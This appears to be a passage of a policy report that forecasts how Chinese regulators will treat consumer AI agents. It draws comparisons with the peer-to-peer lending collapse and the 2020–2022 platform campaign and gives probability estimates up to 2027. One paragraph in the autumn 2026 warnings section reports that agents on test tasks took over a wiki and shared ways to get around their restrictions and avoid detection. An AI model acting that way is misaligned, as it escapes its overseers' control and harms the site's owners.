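Foreign experience suggests that early rules would have reduced the losses but might not have saved the industry. Huang says that LendingClub in the United States and Zopa in Britain lasted because they never guaranteed lenders' principal. But LendingClub closed its service for small investors at the end of 2020, Zopa did the same a year later, and both are now banks.

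China's own payment companies make a better comparison, because they grew up in the same years and under the same guidelines. Guo Shuqing recalled that some of them also misbehaved, investing the money customers kept with them for shopping in products that escaped the usual rules. The authorities made the companies deposit that money with the central bank, and Alipay and WeChat Pay kept operating. The central bank had been licensing payment companies since 2011, so it knew who they were and could threaten to revoke their licenses. But there were also far fewer of them than lending platforms, which made them easier to supervise, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a clear regulator from that of a manageable number of firms.

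### Which parts carry over to agents

| Feature | Peer-to-peer lending | Consumer agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Hundreds of thousands lost savings at once and knew which platform owed them | Scattered users lose files, data or a payment, and some never notice | Mostly not |
| Contagion | One failure made lenders withdraw from other platforms | One malicious add-on can reach many users within a day, but a repair can travel as fast | In part |
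| Protest risk | High, because victims shared a grievance and a target | Low, unless many people lose savings through one product | Mostly not |
| Strategic value to the state | Useful credit that licensed lenders could also provide | A national adoption target, and an industry Beijing has kept out of foreign hands | No |
| Who runs the firms | Thousands of small companies, many with little capital | A few large companies on phones; volunteers, installers and add-on makers around OpenClaw | Only for OpenClaw |
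| Tracing the harm | Easy to see who owed what, hard to get it back | Hard to prove what the agent did and why | No |

AI agents and P2P lending are most alike in their early stages. Like the 2015 guidelines, the Implementation Opinions of May 2026 are a joint text that carries no penalties, leaves much of the detail for later and devotes much of its length to promotion. Binding rules on lending came 13 months after the guidelines, and only after Ezubao had collapsed. Longgang and Wuxi offered money for OpenClaw before the Implementation Opinions existed, much as Shenzhen, the city that includes Longgang, had rewarded internet finance companies. The markets for agent add-ons also resemble early P2P lending, because anyone can enter them cheaply and nobody has a full list of the sellers.

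However, the Chinese state has reacted much faster to agents than it did to peer-to-peer lending. MIIT's vulnerability database carried a warning about OpenClaw less than three months after the software's release, and the national policy followed three months later. Agents also entered a more regulated market, which already had phone licences, model filings and supervision of payment companies. Even in 2015, the banking regulator had no comparable controls over lending websites.

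The harm also differs in scale. According to Caixin, about 50 million people had money on lending platforms at the peak, while China had some 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw at the height of the craze. Most of the harm users have described so far is on the scale of Luo's lost client reports.

Beijing is unlikely to shut down agents altogether, for two reasons. It could do without P2P because banks and licensed lenders could serve the same borrowers, but it has no substitute for agents if it wants 70 percent adoption by 2027. The companies are also harder to dispense with, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can afford tests, filings and compensation, while most lending platforms couldn't find a bank to hold their clients' money.

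Even the closure of P2P lending ended only one legal form of online credit. Lufax won approval for a consumer finance business. Some other platforms became licensed online lenders or found borrowers for banks, a business that Ant Group dominated until regulators halted its stock-market listing in November 2020. An equivalent outcome for agents would allow large companies to keep offering phone assistants under licence, while paid installers and unchecked add-on markets would disappear. Volunteers could still publish the code, but ordinary users would find it harder to get.

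Because harm from agents is hard to trace, a public shock like the one Ezubao caused is less likely, and so is a sudden ban. But that shock also forced the authorities to act within months. Thousands of small wrong payments and leaked passwords might never create the same urgency, so weak rules for agents could last longer than they did for lending.

The exception is an agent that invests people's savings. Many users might lose money on the same day, and they would know whom to blame. A fraudster could also sell a "trading agent" that promised guaranteed returns but used hardly any AI, as Ezubao sold investments in projects that didn't exist. Regulators could stop such products without announcing a ban by withholding the financial permit that CAC's July draft on internet services would require before telecoms approval. Lending platforms had to seek approvals in a similar order after 2016,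 and hardly any got past the first step.

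## What does the 2020–2022 campaign against internet platforms show?

In November 2020, the same month the last peer-to-peer lending platform closed, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest stock-market listing. Over the next year and a half they fined, investigated or summoned most of the country's big internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which now make consumer agents or own the apps that agents need. The campaign is a closer parallel to agents than peer-to-peer lending is, because the state wanted the internet companies to survive.

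### Four cases

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) describes the next ten days. On 31 October a financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should face the same regulation. Four regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing changes in the regulatory environment.

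Akin Gump's *China Fintech* (2020) describes the main change, a draft rule that the central bank and the banking regulator published on 2 November. It would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant's listing documents showed that banks funded almost 98 percent of its loans, so its share of a 10,000-yuan loan would have risen from about 200 yuan to 3,000. The draft was open for comment until 2 December and had no legal force when the exchange acted. The exchange relied instead on the rules for its technology board, which let it postpone a listing when a major event puts a company's eligibility in doubt.

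SAMR, the market regulator, opened its case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020. Alibaba had made merchants "choose one from two", which barred them from also selling on rival sites. SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China of 455.712 billion yuan, according to Mondaq's *Alibaba Fined 18.2 Billion Yuan for Monopoly*. The law allowed up to 10 percent. Alibaba waived its right to a defence and a hearing, and SAMR announced the fine only four days after presenting its objections, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*.

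Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although CAC had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later CAC announced a cybersecurity review and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. CAC ended the review on 21 July 2022 by fining Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the company's fine at more than 4 percent of annual revenue, close to the maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law.

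That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. CAC could apply it because, by its account, Didi's violations had started in 2015 and never stopped. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates CAC's findings, including that Didi illegally collected almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and excessively collected 8.3 billion records of clipboard contents and installed apps. A phone agent that operates the screen handles similar material, though with the user's permission. CAC also accused Didi of harming national security but kept the details secret, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

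MIIT, the industry ministry, announced a six-month campaign against the whole internet industry on 26 July 2021. Caixin's *Ministry Launches Six-Month Campaign to Clean Up Internet Platforms* (2021) reports that it covered eight areas and 22 "specific scenarios", from misleading pop-ups to disrupting rivals. One target was link blocking. WeChat users could not send each other direct links to products on Taobao, and Taobao did not accept WeChat Pay. Caixin's *Chinese Internet Firms Told to Tear Down ‘Walls’ That Block Links* (2021) reports that the ministry ordered 25 companies to review themselves and in September told them to open up gradually.

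| Case | Agency | Legal basis | Dates | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Shanghai Stock Exchange, after financial regulators intervened | Rules of the technology board | 3 November 2020 | Suspension of the listing |
| Alibaba | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law, articles 17, 47 and 49 | 24 December 2020 to 10 April 2021 | 18.228 billion yuan |
| Didi | CAC | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | 2 July 2021 to 21 July 2022 | Removal from app stores; 8.026 billion yuan; 1 million yuan each for two executives |
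| Link blocking | MIIT | Its own departmental rules | July 2021, for six months | Orders to correct the practice |

MIIT's case had the weakest legal basis and the least lasting result. Reuters (2021) reported that by October 2021 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, was saying that companies had resolved link blocking. But Taobao did not open fully to WeChat Pay until September 2024, and many of the same companies now keep ByteDance's phone assistant out of their apps.

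### Campaigns as a method

A rectification campaign is a time-limited drive in which agencies order companies to correct listed practices. MIIT's drive followed the usual order. It published a list of bad practices, told companies to inspect themselves and correct what they found, and reserved penalties for those that did too little. SAMR and three other bodies had done something similar in April 2021, days after the Alibaba fine, when they summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to stop exclusionary practices. The companies published pledges, and JD.com, Alibaba's main rival in online shopping, promised to comply better with five laws, including those on advertising and prices.

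Regulating by campaign goes back to the Communist Party's revolutionary years. The political scientists Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry, on whom Zhang draws, describe campaigns as a way for leaders to break through bureaucratic routine. Campaigns are fast because an agency that has summoned 34 companies does not need to prove that any of them committed a violation. But companies have learned to wait them out. Zhang notes that earlier campaigns went too far at their height and deterred little afterwards, because the market expected them to end.

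### Why the agencies waited, then all moved at once

JD.com complained to the antitrust authority about "choose one from two" in 2015, five years before SAMR opened its case. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, gave the best-known explanation for the delay and the sudden reversal. Her 2022 article covers the campaign's rise. Her 2024 book, *High Wire*, also covers its retreat and compares Chinese regulation to a pyramid of acrobats on a tightrope.

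In this account, top leaders have great power but little information. They can't follow every industry, so they set a general direction and leave the details to ministries. In the 2010s that direction was growth, as the Internet Plus plan made clear. The State Council's work reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 all promised "accommodative and prudential" regulation, which officials understood as an instruction to regulate lightly.

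Internet companies worked to keep regulation light. They let politically connected investors buy shares early, which gave influential people a reason to oppose tough rules, and they hired former officials. They also lobbied over draft laws and rules. The 2018 E-Commerce Law took five years and four readings, during which lawmakers dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties for platforms. Draft rules on ride-hailing would have required labour contracts for drivers, but the final version let companies choose other kinds of agreement.

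Regulators had little reason to object, because an official who slowed a favoured industry risked blame, and Xi's anti-corruption drive had made officials even more cautious. Antitrust officials handled JD.com's complaint under weaker laws, whose fines Alibaba could treat as a business cost. For years they also left mergers unreviewed if a company used the offshore ownership structure common among Chinese internet firms, because reviewing a deal might have implied that the structure was legal. As a result, senior officials were slow to learn of problems.

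According to Zhang, Ma's speech embarrassed the financial regulators in public and led them to report the full extent of their worries about Ant to the top leadership. The Politburo gave a wider signal on 11 December 2020, when it made stronger antitrust enforcement and preventing the excessive expansion of capital a priority. SAMR opened the Alibaba case 13 days later.

Agencies then competed to enforce, since enforcement showed loyalty and brought them staff, money and wider authority. The central bank's draft rules on payments in January 2021 mentioned breaking up companies, though the Anti-Monopoly Law did not provide that remedy for abuse of dominance and gave the central bank no power to impose it. SAMR sent Alibaba 16 requests along with the fine, some about data and consumer protection. CAC gained a role in vetting foreign listings. In November 2021 SAMR's antitrust bureau rose to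 vice-ministerial rank, with reported plans to grow from about 40 officials to 150 in five years. The Wire China's *China's Tech Rectification* (2023) also concludes that SAMR used the campaign to raise its profile and funding.

Lobbying continued even during the campaign. SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines of November 2020 would have let the agency skip defining a market in difficult cases. The final version, three months later, dropped that provision.

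Yan (2025), reviewing the book *High Wire*, summarises three phases of regulation (lax, harsh and easing) and says the campaign ended abruptly after 18 months.

### How the campaign eased

The costs showed first in share prices. By July 2021, five months after their peak, Chinese technology companies had lost more than $800 billion in market value. According to an extract from Zhang's book, the loss had reached $2 trillion by March 2022, and Alibaba, Meituan and Didi had each fallen by more than half.

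On 16 March 2022 Liu He's committee, which had cleared the way for action against Ant, called for an early end to the rectification of large platforms. Hong Kong's index of technology shares rose 22 percent that day. In late April the Politburo promised to complete the campaign and move to routine supervision. The economy grew only 0.4 percent year on year in the second quarter and 3 percent for the full year, against a target of about 5.5 percent. In December the Party's annual economic conference urged platforms to contribute more to growth, jobs and international competitiveness, according to Global Neighbours' *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China’s Internet Platforms Fairer*.

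The sequence fits the view that economic pain caused the retreat. Falling share prices are the stronger evidence, because Liu He's committee was responding to a market rout. The effect of slower growth is harder to isolate, because Covid lockdowns and a property slump did much of the damage in 2022, and leaders might have wanted to reassure business even if the campaign had done no economic harm. Regulators had also finished much of what they set out to do. China Policy's *Didi fined C¥8 bn for data security breaches* cites the slowdown but also notes that the system of data protection laws was nearly complete.

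Regulators still pursued the open cases after the campaign eased. CAC fined Didi four months after Liu He's statement, and financial regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023. Investors welcomed the fines because they ended the investigations.

Weak growth later led to more scrutiny of platforms. They competed for thrifty shoppers by squeezing merchants, for example with "refund only" policies that let buyers keep the goods. Caixin's *The Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform and Balance* (2025) describes how economic pressure led regulators to look again at pricing, working conditions and algorithms. A slowdown therefore does not always make Beijing lenient, since it made leaders worry about investors in 2022 but about price wars by 2024.

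### Was it a pendulum?

Rogier Creemers of Leiden University disputes the view that regulation swings between extremes. In *The Great Rectification* (2023), he argues that regulators wanted to fix problems in the industry and fit it to a changed development policy. He lists six goals, including limiting financial risk, keeping control of content and supporting technology. A DigiChina commentary rejects the word "crackdown" because it suggests that the old conditions will return. It argues that the new approach to big technology companies will evolve but "will not be unwound".

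Zhang argues that Chinese regulation keeps moving through cycles of easing and tightening, in a Project Syndicate interview that The Strategist published as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. The evidence since 2022 partly supports both Zhang and Creemers. The data laws, the larger antitrust bureau and the review of foreign listings all survived, as Creemers would expect, but enforcement slowed, as Zhang would expect. The difference matters less to companies than it seems, because an agency can immediately use a law it rarely enforced in calm years when the mood changes.

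Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, two American specialists on China, offer a more political explanation. They point out that inequality and gaps in regulation had existed for years, and that the campaign came shortly before the 20th Party Congress of 2022. They think Xi's administration wanted to give officials a chance to prove their loyalty and competence. Zhang accepts that the campaign strengthened the state's grip but considers this explanation incomplete, because inequality and the conflict between Ant and its regulators were both real problems. The central bank had been drafting tougher rules for companies like Ant since 2018, two years before Ma's speech.

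That reply creates a difficulty for Zhang's account, because a central bank that spent two years preparing rules was hardly inert. Zhang treats the central bank as an exception because it has to rescue failing banks, and so suffers from regulatory failure in a way that other agencies do not. This is plausible, but it means that regulators' caution varies with how much a failure would hurt them. The claim that Ma's speech prompted regulators to stop withholding information also rests on press reports with unnamed sources.

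In the review *High Wire* (2025), Yukyung Yeo, a political scientist at Kyung Hee University in Seoul, raises two doubts about applying the model to AI. Yeo questions Zhang's description of CAC as short of capacity compared with MIIT and NDRC, because CAC is close to the Party and has power over other regulators. Yeo also doubts that American caution about regulating AI will make Beijing cautious. Yeo adds that the conditions for a shift from lax to strict enforcement still need to be identified. Without them, the model can explain almost any level of enforcement after the event.

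### What to look for with agents

The four cases make the model easier to test, because they show what each step looked like from outside.

In the 2020–2022 campaign, the signal from above was a published statement by a body senior to all the ministries that changed the official line. In December 2020, a Politburo statement replaced the "accommodative and prudential" line of the previous three years, and several agencies acted on it within months. The March 2026 warnings about OpenClaw were not such a signal, because emergency response bodies issued them under their ordinary powers while the State Council's adoption target stayed in place. A Politburo statement that described agents as disorderly would be one, as would a State Council work report that stopped promoting them.

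The agency with the most to lose moved first. Financial regulators started with Ant, and SAMR followed within two months. CAC acted eight months after Ant's listing was halted, and MIIT nearly nine. By the same logic, the central bank or the securities regulator would act first if AI agents began to lose people's savings, and CAC would act first after a large leak of screen data.

The drives also ran at very different speeds. SAMR finished its Alibaba case in 107 days, unusually fast for a case of this kind. MIIT gave its drive six months, and its minister announced success on link blocking less than three months in. CAC's Didi case took just over a year. If a drive against AI agents were still producing new cases after two years, it would look more like the lasting change Creemers describes than Zhang's pendulum.

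MIIT joined the campaign without publicly resisting it, even though the companies belonged to the industry it promotes. It joined late, used its own rules and focused on access between platforms, which overlapped with SAMR's antitrust work. Zhang's account predicts that an agency promoting an industry will behave this way once the leadership has spoken. Applied to agents, the account predicts that MIIT would tighten its phone licences within months of a signal from the leadership. If MIIT instead exempted phone makers or defended them publicly, that would be evidence against the account. MIIT's November 2026 notice on agent phones does not settle the question, because it came without a campaign.

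### Where the comparison fails

Agents are a declared national priority, with a numerical target and a deadline. Internet platforms were a priority too, so the difference is real but smaller than it appears. The State Council backed Internet Plus in 2015, and Ant's listing was meant to be a triumph for Shanghai's new technology board, but the listing was still halted.

The stronger difference is that the campaign steered companies towards the kind of technology that includes agents. In December 2020 a commentary in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, criticised internet companies for fighting over grocery sales and told them to pursue scientific innovation. Alibaba announced new money for its cloud business, and Meituan raised $10 billion for delivery vehicles and robots. However, officials might not see an agent that mostly orders groceries as the kind of innovation they wanted.

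The law also plays a different part for AI companies, which have had rules written for them almost from the start, while platforms grew up in gaps between rules. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that many of these AI rules protect the public very little and mainly serve to inform and coordinate the industry. A company that has filed its model has a form of official acceptance that Ant's lending business lacked.

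The early warnings about OpenClaw suggest that information should also travel faster. Zhang is less confident that this will be enough. According to the University of Cologne's summary of her paper, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she is concerned that when a whole society is mobilised to spread AI, leaders may not see the harm until it is too late to reverse.

Agents also have not caused the kind of grievances that platforms had by 2020. Couriers had protested over pay, merchants over exclusivity and restaurants over commissions, and Ma had publicly insulted the regulators. Users of agents are not comparably organised, and no founder of an agent company has challenged regulators in this way.

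Didi's case depended least on such grievances. CAC acted because Didi, which held sensitive data, had listed on a foreign stock exchange against CAC's advice. Leaders still wanted ride-hailing to grow at the time. The same concern about foreign control motivated NDRC's decision on Manus in spring 2026, when an adoption target for agents was already in place.

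## Will promotion or security prevail for consumer agents?

Promotion has so far prevailed on whether people in China may use agents, while agencies concerned with security have gained some influence over how companies sell them. Almost every official document supports both promotion and security, so the documents alone don't show which is prevailing. It is easier to check what a company must do before launching an agent and whether regulators later take agents off the market.

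### Four outcomes that anyone can check

| Outcome | Test | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No filing duty | No national rule makes the maker of a general consumer agent file or register it before launch | Holds |
| Filing in sensitive sectors | A national rule requires filing for agents in named fields such as finance, or above a size or risk threshold, but not for others | Item 11 of the May policy points this way, but no rule exists |
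| Filing for all | A national rule requires filing for every consumer agent offered to the public | Does not hold |
| Campaign with removals | A central body runs a time-limited drive that names agents that carry out tasks, and has at least 100 removed | Has not happened |

The first three outcomes are mutually exclusive, but a campaign, the fourth, could accompany any of them. The tests don't count the filing that CAC already requires for the model behind an assistant, because that filing doesn't examine what the agent can do. They also don't count custom chatbot characters. If they did, the fourth outcome might already have happened, because CAC said that in a 2025 drive against the misuse of AI it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including some it called agents.

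The first outcome holds because CAC appears to have published no filing rule for agents. The newest rule with practical force, MIIT's November notice on agent phones, comes close to a filing duty for those devices. According to Eastmoney, the manufacturer must submit its upgrade plan and send MIIT a report afterwards. Eastmoney describes a lighter task for the maker of an agent that users download themselves, who must check that it works on each device and list the compatible models in the settings.

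The notice also favours app owners in the dispute over access to apps. App stores are to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps, and an agent must not force access to an app without that consent. ByteDance's protocol instead treats an app owner's silence as consent. MIIT's default protects users from mistakes, but also WeChat and Taobao from a rival. The notice's effect on Doubao depends on whether simulated taps count as forced access, which press accounts don't explain.

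### What analysts expected

Qiheng Chen, a non-resident fellow at the Asia Society, expected growth to come first. In spring 2026 he told Domino Theory that policy documents and speeches had increasingly emphasized innovation over the previous three years. He also thought regulators enforced selectively, watching big companies and sparing start-ups, which find compliance more expensive. He said regulation could follow "once the technology settles into the next phase". In the same article, Alfred Wu expected a ministerial-level regulation for agents like OpenClaw at some point.

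In *Why China is raising lobsters*, published in the newsletter International Intrigue, Fowler, Dicker and Zhang predicted a crackdown. They wrote that the Party usually welcomes a new technology, studies it and then regulates it heavily so that it strengthens central authority. They placed OpenClaw in about the second phase and wrote that a "phase-three crackdown can't be far off". In their view, Beijing had so far limited its ban on the program to official devices because the technology was new, the craze had brought local benefits, and Beijing regarded wide use of AI as the key to economic and technological supremacy.

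The research firm Trivium China took a fourth position in July, after Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its *Regulating open source* (2026) concluded that regulation was becoming a higher priority for Beijing and that Xi ranked stability ahead of near-term gains. In this view, Beijing accepts slower progress rather than promoting AI first and controlling it later, because it is planning for a decade and cares more about who uses AI well than about who builds the strongest model first.

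| Forecast from March 2026 | Events by early December | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: no national AI law for several years | No published bill | Right so far, but the period has barely begun |
| Chen: growth first, regulation once the technology settles | A mostly promotional policy in May; phone rules seven weeks after the first consumer agent phone went on sale | Half right |
| Wu: a ministerial-level regulation | A policy opinion in May and a notice in November, neither of them a formal departmental rule | Not yet |
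| International Intrigue: a crackdown before long | No national campaign against task agents | Wrong so far |
| The Wire China: identity codes for agents as a possible rule | National standards on identity codes in the first half of the year, applied to phones in November | Right, though the wording is "should" |

Wu's forecast is more accurate if read loosely, because the November notice comes from a ministry and companies can't ignore it. But the notice covers devices, and Wu was talking about programs like OpenClaw, which users can install on a laptop without MIIT's involvement. Wu and International Intrigue also set no dates, so neither forecast can be proved wrong outright.

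International Intrigue probably got the timing wrong, because the reasons it gave for delay still apply. The 70 percent target is still in place, and local governments still pay companies to build agents. Chen made a smaller mistake in expecting MIIT to wait for agent phones to settle. It did not, perhaps because it can change a licence condition much more easily than a law.

Trivium's forecast is harder to judge because it is less than five months old. Its broad claim fits the warnings officials issued in September. Trivium also thought Beijing might tighten controls on releasing open-source models, which could affect programs like OpenClaw more directly than phone licences do. So far the result has been voluntary advice, such as the passage on open-source software in the September safety framework.

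### Does Chinese AI policy move in cycles?

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment tie the balance between growth and control to how confident leaders are in China's technology and how well the economy is doing. They argue that leaders who feel technologically vulnerable use technology to create growth, while leaders who feel strong reassert control.

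| Period | Confidence in technology | Economy | Policy | Main agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States and catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Investment, little regulation | Science ministry |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High, after successes in facial recognition | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Algorithm rules, platform campaign | CAC |
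| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and American chip controls | 3.1% growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI | CAC and NDRC |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Restored by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | Weak; venture capital for AI start-ups down almost half in early 2025 | Undecided when they wrote | Not yet clear |

Singer and Sheehan argue that until 2025, the strength of China's AI companies and the state of its economy favored the same policy direction, which made policy fairly predictable. The two conditions diverged in the Crossroads period, with strong AI companies in a weak economy, so the model gives no clear forecast for the years that matter to agents.

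Only three of the four periods are complete, which is too few to settle whether growth or confidence in technology has the stronger effect on policy. The two had already diverged in the Go-Go years, when growth was solid but leaders thought China was behind. Policy was permissive then, which hints that confidence in technology counts for more. The 2022 easing suggests the opposite, because it began that March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, when falling share prices were the pressing problem.

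Six weeks after the paper appeared, the State Council clearly chose growth by publishing AI Plus with its adoption targets. The economy has not obviously improved since. Trivium reports that the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell more than 9 percent between 22 June and 17 July 2026. Chinese smartphone shipments fell 4.2 percent in the first half of the year, to about 134 million, according to Yicai Global. Phone makers need something to persuade people to buy new handsets, and MIIT has good reason to hope that agents will do so.

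Confidence in technology is harder to judge in 2026. Trivium describes the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-source models as a once-in-a-generation opportunity for Beijing. In September, however, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, presented American models as a threat. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

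According to Carnegie, a feeling of weakness should lead to looser rules, but here it led the security minister to ask for more control. The difference probably depends on which technology the United States is better at. Looser rules can help Chinese companies catch up when a stronger American chatbot threatens their sales, but they don't protect power stations and banks from a stronger American hacking tool.

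Agents also weaken one reason for the easing after 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators worried less about chatbots because each answer reaches one person, unlike a post that spreads on social media. An agent can publish posts and send messages, and thousands can do so at once. CAC therefore has more reason to worry about an assistant with access to a Weibo account than about a chatbot.

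### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 1 September, China News Service's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported CAC's list of five kinds of security risk in AI. The article's keywords include agents. Version 3.0 of the safety framework followed two weeks later.

The CAC's journal published an article by Chen Yixin that lists six major risks. The first is a threat to political, institutional and ideological security from people who use generative AI to mass-produce rumours cheaply. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

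On 17 September Chen Yixin's ministry published a WeChat article specifically about agents, which Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) summarises. In May and June, a group of OpenAI agents carrying out test tasks had reportedly taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry argued that one agent crossing a line may still be controllable, but that many agents teaching one another to avoid detection breach AI's safety boundaries.

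These warnings are stronger than those in the ministry's March manual on OpenClaw. They come from the top of the security system, and their appearance in CAC's journal suggests that CAC was at least willing to be associated with them. But their examples are American models, political rumours and agents in a test, not Chinese phone assistants making mistaken purchases. The government could take every warning seriously and respond with better cyber defence and limits on foreign models, without restricting Doubao's shopping features.

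The official line on agents has not changed either. The government work report of 5 March 2026 called for a faster roll-out of smart terminals and agents, according to Huanqiu. Zhou reports that in November MIIT described its phone notice as providing an "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) environment. The same Chinese phrase, also translated as "accommodative and prudential", was the official line on internet companies before the 2020 campaign. MIIT used it in a document that adds tests, so it no longer means leaving companies alone, but an agency preparing a crackdown would be unlikely to choose it.

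### Will there be an AI law?

An AI law would be the surest way to create a filing duty with heavy penalties, and Beijing is discussing one again. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it. The 2026 plan returned to AI legislation and, according to China Policy, also covers key uses of AI and shared elements such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply chain security.

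In early November, an official named Wang at the economic planner, NDRC, described planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and regulation of important uses. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, also mentions safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and regular reviews to update old rules. It gives no text of the rules and no timetable. Wang's list closely matches the State Council's plan, so the remarks look like a progress report rather than a new commitment. Notably, though, the planning ministry was the one talking about safety standards.

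MIIT's own language is more cautious. According to a July headline in National Business Daily, the ministry is strengthening "research and reserves" for legislation on AI and other new fields. Chinese officials use that phrase for laws they are not yet ready to draft.

Both the plan and Wang's remarks suggest that several narrower laws or regulations will come before a comprehensive one. That approach would be quicker and would suit agents, which raise specific problems such as authorisation and payment. The legislature normally reads a bill three times, and the E-Commerce Law took five years, so a comprehensive AI law is very unlikely to pass by the end of 2027, though a bill could reach its first reading by then.

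CAC's July draft on internet information services is further along. Comments closed on 2 August, according to CCTV. The draft would require a security assessment, as well as approval from the telecoms authorities, for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. If the final text names agents, it could impose a duty on all of them without a separate rule for agents.

### From past endings to a forecast

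Chinese regulators have already dealt with seven products or industries that resemble consumer agents in some way: online payments, peer-to-peer lending, internet platforms, recommendation algorithms, generative AI, human-like AI and driver assistance. In every case except internet platforms, companies eventually had to file, pass an assessment or get approval, at least above some threshold. A filing duty for some agents would therefore be the usual outcome, but it is unclear whether it will arrive by the end of 2027.

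The wait for binding rules has shrunk from nine years for lending, counted from the first big platform, to eight months for generative AI, counted from ChatGPT. For agents, more than eight months have already passed if the count starts with OpenClaw's spread in February. The percentages below are this report's own judgement, and the adjustments are rough.

| Step | Change | Chance of a filing duty for at least some agents by the end of 2027 |
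|---|---|---|
| Past cases and the recent speed of AI rules | Starting point | 60% |
| Officials have to show 70% adoption by the end of 2027 | −15 | 45% |
| Item 11 already names filing, and CAC has a system and staff for it | +15 | 60% |
| Model filing and phone tests already cover the largest products | −15 | 45% |
| September warnings and Xi's call for new laws | +5 | 50% |

A filing duty slows launches in the same year that officials want to count users toward the adoption target. The target does not rule out regulation, since people who trust agents are more likely to use them, but it gives NDRC and MIIT a concrete argument against any draft that covers every small developer. NDRC can press that argument through a check that Singer and Sheehan describe, introduced after 2022, in which officials assess new regulations for their effect on the economy and on business confidence.

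If a filing duty comes, it will probably cover only some agents. CAC's rules on algorithms, generative AI and human-like AI all limit their heaviest duties to services that can shape opinion or have many users, and two of the three were narrowed between draft and final version. Item 11 also leaves entertainment and office agents to self-regulation. A duty for all agents would most likely start as a register of identity codes that later became compulsory, so the standards SAMR published this year deserve as much attention as CAC's drafts.

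### What could set off a campaign

| Trigger | Example | Likely first mover | Likely first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass financial loss | 10,000 people lose money through one agent or add-on within a month | People's Bank of China for payments, the securities regulator for investments | Orders to payment companies or fund sellers to block agents |
| Leak of state data | An agent exposes files from a ministry or a state-owned company | CAC in public, state security in private | Cybersecurity review and removal from app stores |
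| Harm to minors | Children use agents to get round age checks or buy medicine | CAC | A drive against agents without age controls, probably in the summer |

Mass financial loss is the event most likely to change the rules permanently, because financial regulators can put conditions on companies they already license. Such a loss is plausible, and it would make a filing requirement for financial agents very likely. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could easily compromise millions of WeChat accounts. The worm was not an agent, but an assistant that can read messages and make payments would give such an attacker much more to steal.

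A leak of state data would probably bring the fastest response, though the public might see only part of it, as with the internal notices on OpenClaw in March. The government could ban agents more widely for officials and change nothing for ordinary users. Consumers would face more risk if the agent's maker had foreign owners or sent data abroad, as the Didi case showed.

CAC needs the least support from other agencies when it acts in response to harm to minors. It already runs campaigns every summer to protect children online, and the ban on virtual partners for minors stayed in place when the rules on human-like AI were softened. MIIT would find it hard to publicly defend phone makers against a campaign to protect children.

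None of the three appears to have happened through a task agent since OpenClaw's spread in the spring. Each has perhaps a 10 percent chance of happening publicly by the end of 2027, which makes about 27 percent for at least one. The chance of a campaign with removals is about 60 percent if at least one happens and about 12 percent if none does, since CAC could still add task agents to one of its routine drives. The overall chance of such a campaign is therefore about 25 percent.

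### Probabilities to the end of 2027

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No filing duty for general consumer agents | 50% |
| Filing only in sensitive sectors or above a threshold | 35% |
| Filing for all consumer agents | 15% |
| Campaign with removals at some point before then | 25% |
| A comprehensive AI law in force | Under 5% |
| A nationwide ban on consumer agents | Under 2% |

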